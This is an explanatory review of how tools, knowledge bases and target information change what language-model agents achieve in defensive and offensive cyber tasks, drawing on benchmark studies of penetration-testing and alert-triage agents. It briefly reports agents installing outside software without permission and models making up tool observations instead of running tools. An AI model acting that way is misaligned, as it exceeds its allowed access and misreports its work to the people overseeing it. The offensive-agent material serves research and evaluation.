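# How tools, data sets and information about a target change what a language-model agent can do in cyber operations

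## The model, the agent and the three kinds of added information

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can explain a security alert or draft a script, but it cannot open a log file, test a server or look up a flaw that someone disclosed last week. Since about 2023, researchers and security teams have built agents by connecting such models to programs that can do those things. An agent works in a loop, in which the model chooses a program to run, receives the result and chooses again. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents, whose tasks range from searching source code for flaws to investigating incidents.

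An agent's performance on a cyber task depends on its model and on the programs it can call, the documents it can search and the facts it has about the target system. An augmentation is anything people add that gives a model new actions or new information, and its effect can be large even when the model stays the same. In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) gave agents for ordinary software work a store of procedures and small programs distilled from earlier runs. Two cheaper models then solved 91% and 87% of their tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, up from 29% and 27%. The store was already full when those runs began, and the tasks were of recurring kinds, so the same gain is unlikely on unfamiliar work.

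### What a model does with its input

Software first converts the input, or prompt, into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, a step called inference, and the software turns them back into text. The output depends on the prompt, on some chance in the choice of each token, and on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on each other. Training adjusts the weights over billions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

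A model therefore keeps nothing from one request to the next. Devarajan and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to add performance tracing to a genomics program. It made 50 calls to outside programs and found that the tracing software would not build properly without an extra setting. The transcript disappeared with the session, so a second run would have to find that setting again and process the same 2.84 million tokens of input.

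Putting everything back into the prompt each time is only a partial remedy, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, including its own output. Even within this limit, the AI developer Anthropic reports in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall facts from their input less accurately as the input grows, an effect known as context rot. This is partly because these networks relate every token to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs, and a log extract ten times as long gives the model a hundred times as many pairs to handle. Descriptions of the available programs also take up room. In the *Phronix* work, they reached about 95,000 tokens per request once the agent had roughly 1,150 learned programs.

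### The agent loop

A tool is a program that the model can call and whose output comes back to it as text. The model can only emit text, so it calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in a coding agent from OpenAI. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model returns a final answer. In this agent, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so by the tenth query the model's input normally includes the nine earlier calls and their results.

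Suppose a security team asks an agent whether an unusual sign-in to a mail server needs a person's attention. The starting state is the alert and the team's instructions. The agent's first action is to search the server's logs for other sign-ins by the same account. The observation is the list of times and network addresses that the search returns. This list is added to the prompt, which changes the state by giving the model something to compare with the alert. The agent's next action might be to check whether one of those addresses belongs to the company's remote-access service. If it does, the agent reports that the sign-in looks ordinary and cites the log entries.

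A model without tools could only guess here. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, treats the ability to check a guess against live data as the main advantage tool-using agents have over text-only ones, but also points to a new weakness, which is that an early mistake carries into later steps. If the agent misreads the time zone of the alert, it searches the wrong hours, finds nothing, and may then treat the empty result as evidence.

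Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, write this loop down formally. The agent is a policy $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions $a_i$ given the feedback $s_i$ from the environment. The subscript stands for the three parts of the agent:

$$\theta := \{\mathcal{M},\ mem,\ \mathcal{S}\}$$

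Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the core model, $mem$ is the memory and $\mathcal{S}$ is the scaffolding, the software around the model that holds its instructions, tools and stopping rules. Many engineers call this software a harness. After each action, a check $r(a_i, s_i)$ returns 1 if the action solved the task and 0 otherwise. The agent stores the action and feedback in memory, and the loop runs until the check returns 1 or the agent has used all $N$ rounds. If the environment can be reset, an outer loop can clear the memory and try again, up to $k$ times. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

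An automatic check like this is called a verifier. Wei and colleagues argue that offensive security has unusually many verifiers, because an intruder either has the hidden data or does not. The sign-in case has none, because no program can confirm that a sign-in was innocent. This difference matters for any method that needs many scored attempts.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) treats memory as a policy that governs which past interaction the model sees, including how the software encodes old results and whether anything carries over from one task to the next. Some of that interaction is in the current prompt. The rest may be in files or databases outside it, and has no effect until the software or the agent retrieves it.

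Augmentation can change each part of the agent, as these defensive examples show.

| Part | What it contains | An augmentation that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights | Further training on old alerts that analysts have already judged |
| Memory | Earlier actions, results and notes that can return to the prompt | A running list of the machines that the agent has already checked |
| Scaffolding | Instructions, tools, stopping rules | A log-search tool, or permission to run for 30 rounds instead of 10 |

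### The security terms

Cyber operations include defence as well as attack. The US Department of Defense divides its own into offensive operations, defensive operations, and building and running its networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *defensive cyberspace operations (DCO)* includes both passive and active measures to protect data and networks and keep them usable. The sign-in investigation is a defensive task. A common offensive task is the penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an intruder does. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete test as a series of phases that starts with reconnaissance, in which testers gather information about the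 system, and ends with a report to the owner.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make a system do what its owner does not want. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions, several of which include weak procedures as well as faulty code. An exploit is a program or series of steps that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability.

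The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, gives each one an identifier so that people discussing a flaw know, in the words of its *Terminology* page, that "they are referring to the same thing". According to the program's page *About CVE Records*, the short record for each vulnerability contains its ID, a brief description and references to reports and advisories.

Research on agents often distinguishes two situations by whether a public record of the vulnerability exists. A one-day vulnerability is public, so an agent can look up a description, but some owners have not yet installed the patch. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to those who could fix it, so the agent has no description to find and has to work from the system itself.

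Researchers mostly measure agents in artificial settings. A capture-the-flag challenge is an exercise on a deliberately vulnerable system, which the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. The flag is also used to verify the solution, and He and colleagues find that researchers now use these platforms to train agents as well as to test them. A cyber range is a simulated network for training and testing, and is larger than a capture-the-flag challenge. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* leaflet describes some ranges that include real hardware and imitate internet traffic, web pages and email.

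### Telling the three kinds of information apart

Tool output is the text that a program returns when the agent calls it, such as the rows from a log search. General knowledge is information that holds for many systems, such as CVE records, product manuals and write-ups of solved exercises. The agent usually gets it from a knowledge base, which is a searchable collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software selects passages from the collection, often by similarity to the question, and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Target information consists of facts about the particular system that someone is attacking, testing or defending, such as the software version on a server, the accounts that exist, or the part of the code that contains the flaw.

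These labels overlap because "tool output" describes how a text reached the agent, while "general knowledge" and "target information" describe what the text is about. Most confusion goes away if one asks whether each text concerns one system or many, and whether the agent fetched it or a person supplied it.

A vulnerability scanner is a program that examines a machine and lists its software along with any known flaws. If the agent chose to run the scanner, the report is both tool output and target information. If an administrator ran it last week and pasted the report into the agent's instructions, the report contains the same facts and is still target information, but the agent deserves no credit for obtaining it. An evaluator who wants to measure reconnaissance needs to have the agent run the scan. The pasted report may be a cleaner test of how well the agent ranks repairs.

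A CVE record that matches the defender's own server is harder to classify. The record is general knowledge, because it describes a flaw in a product, usually by version number, and its text is the same for every owner of that product. The server's version number is target information, and so is the conclusion the defender draws from the two, that this server probably has the flaw. The conclusion is uncertain because suppliers sometimes repair an old version without changing its main version number, so a match can be a false alarm until someone checks the server.

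The choice of a general document can give an agent information about its target. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent one CVE record and one server and asks whether the server is safe. By choosing that record out of the whole catalogue, the evaluator has told the agent where to look, even though the record's text is general. Similarly, a write-up of a solved exercise is general knowledge to an agent working on a different exercise, but it gives the solution to an agent working on the same one.

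Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments because, they argue, external knowledge makes it unclear how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from the source of that knowledge. Their agents could learn only from the environment's feedback. This makes the model's contribution clear, but it also makes the setting narrower than real work, where attackers and defenders can read public documents.

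### The two routes back to the model

New information can affect a model's later behavior either as text in the next prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights.

Added information usually reaches the model through the request, a route the agent loop uses at every step. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) distinguishes two ways of delivering stored memory: the software can insert a passage on its own schedule, or the agent can call a memory tool and get the passage as a result. Information in the request can take effect at once and doesn't change the weights. It lasts only as long as the software keeps sending it, so long-running agents rely on summaries or on notes kept outside the context window. The same paper separates the quality of the information from its influence on the agent's actions and from the consequences of those actions, because an agent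 can receive a correct and relevant note and still act as it would have without it.

Fine-tuning happens before the agent starts its task and needs examples, computing time and access to the weights or to a training service. The examples may be documents, the judgements of human analysts, or trajectories from the agent's own successful attempts (self-training). What the model learns is then available in every later request and takes up no space in the context window.

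Any of the three kinds of information can be supplied by either route. A collection of exercise write-ups can serve as a searchable knowledge base or as training data, and He and colleagues list one model, Cipher, whose developers fine-tuned it on 300 such write-ups. For defenders, the choice often depends on how long a fact stays true. For example, if a nightly backup on the mail server sets off a harmless alert, a line of text in the agent's next request is enough to tell it so, and an administrator can delete the line when the backup schedule changes. If the fact were in the weights, correcting it would take another round of training, which might not remove the old information completely. A general skill, such as reading the log format that the company uses on all its machines, changes more slowly and is a better candidate for fine-tuning.

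## Tools: acting on a system and reading the result

### How a tool call works

Before an agent starts work, its developers give the model each tool's name, a sentence or two about what the tool does, and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts and their types. In the sign-in investigation, a log-search tool might accept an account name, a start time and an end time. To request a search, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each input. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the developers define the operations and the model decides when to use them.

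The scaffolding checks that the inputs fit the schema, then runs the search and returns the result as an observation. If the model left out the end time, the scaffolding can return an error message so the model can correct its request in the next round. Developers can also set limits at this point, such as making the scaffolding refuse to search private mailboxes or cut a result of 50,000 lines to the first 200.

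According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a tool's code can run in the user's own application or on the AI company's servers. A log search normally runs on the security team's computers, because the logs are there, while a web search can run on the AI company's servers. In both cases, the model receives the result. If an outside company hosts the model, a team that wants to keep certain records inside its network has to filter them out of the results before sending those results to the model.

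Tool requests and results are both text, so a model can make up a result instead of waiting for the real one. In EnIGMA, an earlier agent for capture-the-flag challenges, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning, its actions and the supposed "observations" in a single response, without touching the system. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* that this occurred mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and affected up to 38.4% of attempts on one older set of challenges. Scaffolding can guard against it by cutting off the model's output at the end of each request and keeping its own record of what the tools returned.

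### What a tool adds

Some tools are useful because they compute exactly. Software suppliers often publish a hash with each update, a fixed-length number computed from the file's contents, so that customers can check that nobody altered the file. A small program computes the hash correctly every time, but a model that tried to produce it by predicting tokens would almost certainly get it wrong. A model that reads ten thousand log lines may report roughly the right number of failed sign-ins, but a search program returns the exact number without filling the context window with the lines.

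Other tools give an agent access to a live system. An agent has to query a mail server to learn which accounts are currently signed in, because that information isn't in the model's weights. The agent can also change the system, for example by locking an account or installing a patch, and it can do things that nobody asked for. In their logs of penetration-testing agents, Peng and colleagues found that agents frequently installed software packages from outside sources without permission.

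An agent can also use tools to check its guesses. If it thinks a patch has removed a vulnerability, it can repeat the scan and see whether the warning has gone. How much a clean scan proves depends on the scanner, which can report only vulnerabilities it recognises.

### One general terminal or many special tools

A terminal is a text interface for typing commands to a computer, and a shell, such as bash, is the program that carries them out. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a terminal can reach files, running processes, logs, test programs and remote machines through one tool, and can combine these in short scripts. A special-purpose tool does one job, such as searching the sign-in log, and accepts only the inputs defined in its schema.

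On general office work, a shell has recently done better than special-purpose tools. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with each on two benchmarks. With the shell alone, the models scored about 22 to 25 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 5 to 7 higher on the other, and used 19–72% fewer tokens. Adding the special-purpose tools to the shell brought no detectable gain.

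Most of this advantage may come from flexibility rather than from the terminal itself. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares terminal agents with agents that have no files or shell, only one generic tool that can send any request to a business platform. That tool closed nearly all of the gap between terminal agents and agents with a collection of narrow tools.

The result depends on the model, however. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Nemotron-3 550B did slightly better on software repairs with only a shell than with a full set of tools, at about half the cost. A Mistral model solved 23.2% more of the same repairs with the full set. With only the shell, 32.8% of its runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 1.2% with all the tools. Models learn particular tool formats in training, and some kept requesting those tools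 after the experimenters had removed them.

None of those were security tasks. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) provides some evidence that structure helps in defensive work. Its benchmark divides threat hunting, the search for intruders who have set off no alarm, into 30 tasks and gives the model nine standard operations to work through them. Models did better this way than when they reasoned freely. However, the comparison did not include models using a terminal, and it predates the models that Mak and colleagues used.

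The stronger argument for special tools in security is that they limit what an agent can do. An agent with a shell on the mail server could delete the logs by mistake, which an agent with only a log-search tool could not do. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and a fixed catalogue of tools where security or compliance rules require one.

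### Letting a model query the evidence behind an alert

Security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate, and many alerts come with almost no explanation. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested whether a model judges such an alert better when it can query the logs. They selected two half-hour windows from a public data set that includes an attack on a web server. One window is from the attack, which included repeated password guessing, and the other is from a quiet period on the same server. For each window they invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and asked the model to classify it as malicious, benign or uncertain.

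In the simpler condition, the model received the alert and a short overview of the network monitoring logs, with counts of events, the most frequent alert types and the busiest addresses. In the other, the model planned an investigation. It could pick up to four ready-made database queries and write one of its own, and it had to choose keywords for searching the server's text logs. Ordinary code then ran the plan under tight limits. The model's own query could only read data, covered only the chosen time window and returned at most five rows. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third either gave a verdict or triggered one more round. Four models each completed 100 runs per window in each condition.

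| Model | Attack window: runs judged malicious, overview only | Attack window: with queries | Quiet window: runs judged benign, overview only | Quiet window: with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |

With only the overview, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "uncertain" every time. (Eilertsen and colleagues write that every model called the attack benign at this stage, but in their table of verdicts only Gemma did so consistently.) When it could run queries, GPT-5-mini called the attack malicious in all 100 runs. The useful evidence was simple. In one printed example, the investigation found 286 failed sign-ins to one account from one address that were not in the overview.

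All 100 runs concern the same half-hour of the same attack, so the 100% result shows that the model was consistent but doesn't measure how often it would catch other attacks. The investigating model also had a planning step, a summary and the chance of a second round, so the queries were not the only difference between the two conditions.

On the quiet window, the queries did not help GPT-5-mini. It asked for a second round in 98 of 100 runs and still answered "uncertain" in every one. Part of the difficulty is that a few log entries can establish an attack but cannot rule one out, so a query that returns five rows is little help in showing that nothing happened. The instructions also pushed the model toward "uncertain" by telling it to be strict about calling anything benign.

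Other designers make a similar choice deliberately. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a triage agent's instructions treat a missed attack as much worse than a harmless event passed to a person. The agent can close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert's content shows no sign of an attack. That rule is sensible, but it lets the agent pass on uncertain alerts with little effort and leaves the analysts to investigate them.

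If a team received 100 alerts, 5 of them real, and the rates in the table held, GPT-5-mini would flag all 5 real alerts and leave all 95 false alarms for people to check. Analysts could still use its answers to check the alerts marked "malicious" first. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and cheaper model, would flag 4 or 5 of the real alerts and close about 85 of the false alarms. Gemma's perfect score on the quiet window was worthless because, with only the overview, it called everything benign, including the attack.

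*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of what agents can do with log queries. It has 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks and 16.4 million log records. The attacks were advanced persistent threats, meaning intrusions by skilled attackers who try to stay in a network for a long time. For each action by the attacker, the benchmark checks whether the evidence was in the logs, whether the agent's queries returned it, and whether the agent's report cited it. Across eleven models, the queries returned enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the logs could reveal, but the citations in the reports supported only 25.0%. Agents therefore often retrieved evidence that they did not cite.

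### Thirteen penetration-testing systems and two plain coding agents

Developers of penetration-testing agents have mostly tested their own systems on tasks they chose themselves, so it is hard to tell from their scores which tools matter. In April 2026, Peng and colleagues published a comparison of 13 open-source systems on one benchmark. All 13 ran on the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, so differences in score should come from the scaffolding and tools.

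The tasks were 22 web challenges (nine easy, nine medium and four hard) from a set of 104 by the security company XBOW. XBOW had commissioned original challenges, which makes it less likely that a model saw the solutions in training. The agents received no source code or other inside information. Each system tried every challenge twice and succeeded if it submitted the right flag. Each success earned 2, 3 or 5 points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. More than 15 people with a security background then spent four months reading over 1,500 logs.

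Peng and colleagues added two plain coding agents for comparison, built on the commercial programs Claude Code and Kimi CLI. Each had a short prompt and the tools of one of the 13 specialised systems, without its library of prepared skills. The plain agents scored 69 and 72. The specialised systems scored from 18 to 88, and nine of them scored below both plain agents. Peng and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor handling of memory, and some to searchable knowledge bases that misled the agents. On hard challenges, each plain agent earned only 5 of the 40 available points, while the best specialised system earned 15.

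To test the number of tools directly, they ran one system in two versions.

| Challenges | Maximum points | Version with 30 tools | Version with 115 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 | 28 | 32 |
| Medium | 54 | 27 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | 55 | 58 |

The three-point difference equals one medium challenge solved in one run, and Peng and colleagues attribute it to chance. Another system's score ranged from 55 to 99 depending on the model it used. However, the experiment used one system and two runs per challenge, so it could easily miss a modest benefit from the extra tools.

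The 115-tool version used specialised security programs more as challenges got harder, from 19.6% of its calls on easy challenges to 40.6% on hard ones. The 30-tool version had few such programs and wrote its own code instead. Python scripts made up 11.2% of its calls on easy challenges and 29.3% on medium ones. It outscored the larger version on medium challenges, so its own scripts were an adequate substitute there.

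On hard challenges the smaller version solved nothing, and the larger version succeeded in one of its eight attempts. Peng and colleagues conclude that improvised code cannot replace specialised tools on such tasks, but their data only partly support this. The model's ability to write scripts was not enough to solve these challenges, but having the specialised tools made little difference either.

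A large tool set can even hurt performance. For one medium challenge, the 115-tool version had a program made for that kind of flaw but never called it. It used most of its rounds on general-purpose tools and failed both times, while the 30-tool version solved the challenge at least once. Peng and colleagues suggest that systems should select the relevant tools for each stage of a task instead of offering the model all of them at once.

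Agents need to be able to use their tools, not just have more of them. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the records of 200 failed attempts by five systems. In 42% of them, the agent had a sound idea but lacked the right tool, got a command wrong or misread the output. When they gave one system the tool documentation it had been missing, its success rate on the 104 XBOW challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

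In the other 58% of failures, the agent had adequate tools but forgot passwords it had already found, committed too early to one approach, or kept gathering information without acting on it. Better tools therefore help more often on shorter tasks. They would have resolved 68% of the failures on XBOW, where most challenges need one to three steps. On a simulated company network where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted despite better tools.

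These results are compatible with the 30-tool experiment. Clear instructions help an agent a lot when it needs a tool it can't imitate, but adding 85 tools helps little if the agent can do most of their work with a script. Deng and colleagues also found that aids of this kind become less useful as models improve, because newer models already know how to operate common security programs. The gain from 27% to 38% was on GPT-4o, so current models would probably gain less.

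### How much detail the observation contains

Tool results also differ in how much information they give the model. One of the 13 systems used Claude Code as its scaffolding, like one of the plain agents, but it made the model test for flaws by writing Python scripts instead of typing commands. On one medium challenge, the web application rejected a test input, and the system kept only the label "BLOCKED" from this attempt. The plain agent worked directly in the terminal and received the application's full response, which showed what the application would not accept, so it could change the part that had caused the rejection. The plain agent solved the challenge, while the specialised system failed in both runs.

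Suppose an agent doing defensive work has to find out why a backup server can no longer send its nightly report through the mail server, and there are eight plausible causes. If the observation contains only the word "failed", the agent can't rule out any of them. It has to test them one at a time, and each test adds another call and another uninformative result to the prompt. If the observation includes the mail server's message that a security certificate expired yesterday, the agent can go straight to the certificate.

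The contrast in Peng and colleagues' logs is only one example, and the two agents differed in other ways. Writing a script for every test takes longer than typing a command and can introduce errors. Over all 22 challenges, the specialised system scored 68 and the plain one scored 69. Measuring the effect of detail would require running the same agent twice and changing only the text of its observations.

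Tools can also return too much text. In another of the 13 systems, a single tool result was longer than the model's context window, and the session crashed. Summarising old results would not have helped, because the new one was too long on its own. Scaffolding has to limit a result before it enters the prompt. It can do this without reducing the result to a label, for example by saving the full output to a file, returning the error message and the first lines, and letting the agent search the file for the rest.

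### Programs that wait for an answer

Most of the tools described so far take a request, return a result and stop. Others, such as debuggers, keep running and wait for the next command. A debugger pauses another program partway through so that a person can inspect it. *InspectCoder* (2025) contrasts tools such as text search, which can run on their own at any time, with debuggers, where each command depends on the ones before it. Scaffolding that waits for each command to finish cannot operate a program like a debugger, which keeps running.

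EnIGMA was an early system for giving models interactive tools in security, which let the model work with a debugger or keep a connection to a server open. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stronger integration of tools substantially improved results on several security benchmarks.

A more general solution is to let the agent type into an ordinary terminal. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' test environment, the agent also sets how long to wait, then receives whatever text has appeared. This works for any interactive text-based program, so developers don't have to build a separate wrapper for each one. Debuggers still pose a problem, because agents have to piece together the state of a paused program from many small commands. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) argues that agents need interfaces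 that summarise this state at a higher level.

Newer models also rely heavily on scripts. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the phase where the agent exploits a flaw, the most common technique was writing and running a script that solves the challenge, at 40% of steps. The median model recovered the flag in 87% of its runs on a set of Hack The Box challenges that Milner and colleagues credit to EnIGMA's developers, but the records contained a real exploit for only 81% of those flags. Models have improved so much since EnIGMA that the rise in scores is weak evidence of which kind of tool is best.

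A terminal alone does not make an agent capable. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested ten moderately priced models on ten challenges. With timed waits and web search, the best model completed on average only 35% of the intermediate steps.

Interactive programs still cause problems for recent systems. Peng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent called a program that was not installed. The operating system asked whether to install it and waited for a yes or no. The scaffolding could read the output but could not detect that the system was waiting for input, so the run hung. A terminal with a time limit would have returned the question to the model, which could have answered it.

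## Data sets: searching general security knowledge

Searching stored documents is also a tool call, but it returns text written before the task began, usually not about any particular system. Developers add these searches because new vulnerabilities appear every day after a model's training ends. Peng and colleagues sort the documents in penetration-testing knowledge bases into practical instructions for particular techniques, write-ups of solved exercises, and standard references such as the CVE catalogue. A defender's knowledge base might also hold suppliers' advisories and security companies' reports on attackers.

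### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, because a whole manual would take up too much of the context window. One system that Peng and colleagues surveyed cuts security manuals into 750-word pieces. Neighbouring passages often overlap a little, so that a cut is less likely to separate a warning from its explanation.

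A separate, smaller embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. "The user could not sign in" and "login failure" share no words, but their vectors should be similar.

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$. The software compares $q$ with the vector $d$ of every passage, most often by cosine similarity:

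$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between the question's vector and a passage's vector is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. The software sorts the passages by this score, takes the top few (five is a common choice) and adds their text to the language model's prompt beside the question. The model does not receive the vectors or the lower-ranked passages.

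Many systems add a keyword search, which looks for exact words, or a reranker, a slower model that rescores the first results. In an agent, either the model writes the query when it calls a search tool, or the scaffolding supplies one, which it can build from the agent's latest step.

### Why the closest passage can be the wrong one

Suppose an agent is helping an administrator who runs version 5 of a mail server, and it asks the knowledge base whether a flaw in attachment previews affects that version. The supplier has published two advisories. The one for version 4 describes the preview flaw in almost the same words as the question. The one for version 5 gives the answer the administrator needs, but it is a terse list of component names and build numbers. With invented vectors of only three numbers each:

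| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query about version 5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| Advisory for version 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 |
| Advisory for version 5 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64 |

Each vector has length 1 (for the query, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1), so the division in the formula changes nothing. The wrong advisory scores much higher. If only the top result reaches the agent, it may recommend a patch for software that the administrator does not run.

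Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one stands for "version", but the same difficulty arises. Peng and colleagues note that the version numbers of two services may differ by one character and so look nearly identical as vectors, even though the services have different flaws.

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested retrieval on 100 questions about 34 documents, drawn from the versioned documentation and release notes of ordinary software. A standard system that retrieved the five closest passages answered 58% correctly, and a system that also recorded which version each passage belonged to answered 90%. On the 20 questions about the content of one particular version, the standard system did poorly, with 11 correct, while the version-aware system answered all 20. Huwiler and colleagues both wrote the questions and built the version-aware system,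 and with a much smaller language model the overall gain was only from 47% to 55%.

In the mail-server example, the obvious remedy is to discard every advisory that does not mention version 5 before ranking the rest. The right advisory's score of 0.64 is then enough, because no other advisory outranks it. But exact matching misses records that use a different version format or product name.

Inconsistent names are a particular problem in threat intelligence, the information defenders collect about attackers and their methods. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CTIConnect*, a benchmark of 1,860 questions on such material. They note that one Russian state-sponsored group appears as "APT29", "Cozy Bear" or "Nobelium", depending on which company wrote the report. Reports also describe in ordinary prose what the standard catalogues list under technical labels. Across ten models, retrieval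 methods designed around these mismatches beat plain vector search by up to 35.2% on questions that link one catalogue to another. General-purpose improvements, such as a reranker, recovered at most 1–5% of that gap.

### CRAKEN: checking what the search returns

If a search can return a plausible but wrong passage, a natural response is to check the passage before the agent sees it. Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *CRAKEN*, built an agent for capture-the-flag challenges that does this. One model plans and hands out subtasks to others that carry them out. At each handover, the scaffolding runs a loop:

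1. It turns the subtask into a query and retrieves passages.
2. A model grades whether the passages are relevant. If they are not, a model rewrites the query and the search starts again.
3. A model writes a short hint from the relevant passages.
4. Another call checks the hint against the passages, to catch anything the model made up.
5. A last call asks whether the hint answers the query. If it does, the hint goes to the agent. If not, the query is rewritten and the loop repeats, up to a fixed limit, after which the agent gets no hint.

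Only 43.8% of retrieved documents passed the relevance grade, and 72.7% of the generated hints failed the check against their source. Of the remaining hints, 95.2% passed the final check. In most of the experiments, the same model acted as both agent and grader, so these figures measure how often the model gave its own work a passing grade.

The main knowledge base contained 1,298 write-ups of solved challenges. Shao and colleagues left out write-ups from the competition that supplied their test set, NYU CTF Bench, which has 200 challenges. They also tried a graph search, which stores facts as linked triples (for the mail server, "advisory – applies to – version 5") and follows the links. For comparison they used the same multi-agent system without retrieval. These are the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

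| Knowledge available to the agent | Solved, of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 19% |
| Write-ups | 42 | 21% |
| Write-ups, with graph search added | 44 | 22% |
| Code examples only | 35 | 17.5% |
| Short attack scripts only | 32 | 16% |
| All three collections combined | 31 | 15.5% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that retrieval improves the agent and that write-ups are the best material. But the table gives one score per configuration, and the gaps are small: retrieval gained only 4 challenges. If an agent had an independent 20% chance of solving each of 200 challenges, its total would typically vary by about 6 between runs, and the gap between two such totals by about 8. Real totals probably vary less, because some challenges are nearly certain and many are hopeless for a given agent, but a gap of 4 is still hard to tell from luck.

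Two other results in the paper also show no clear benefit from retrieval. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CRAKEN solved eight challenges that neither of two earlier agents solved, and the version without retrieval solved four that neither of the others did. If each of those 12 challenges was a toss-up between the two systems, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur about 39% of the time. Of the five models Shao and colleagues tested, three did slightly better with retrieval and two did slightly worse. Together, they solved 127 challenges without it and 129 with it, out of 1,000 attempts.

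The percentages for single categories are even less reliable. The success rate on web challenges tripled from 5.3% to 15.8%, but there were only 19 such challenges, so the agent solved three instead of one. The average cost per solved challenge rose from $0.52 to $0.68.

The drop from 42 with write-ups to 31 with everything combined is larger, but it could still be due to chance. A real drop is plausible, because a larger collection contains more passages that resemble the question, and a code example or attack script can push the useful write-up out of the top few results.

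### Removing the knowledge base

The April 2026 comparison of penetration-testing systems, described in the section on tools, is a more direct test. Peng and colleagues chose six of the systems that had a knowledge base and ran each again without it, twice on each of the same 22 challenges. Without the knowledge base, four systems scored higher and two scored lower. The table below also gives the number of successful runs, which can be calculated from the points for each difficulty level.

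| System | How knowledge reached the model | Score with knowledge base (of 130) | Score without | Successful runs of 44, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stored checks run automatically; notes chosen from a list of descriptions | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| B | Search tool | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| C | Notes chosen from a list of descriptions | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| D | Search tool; notes chosen from a list of descriptions | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
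| E | Search tool | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| F | Search tool | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |

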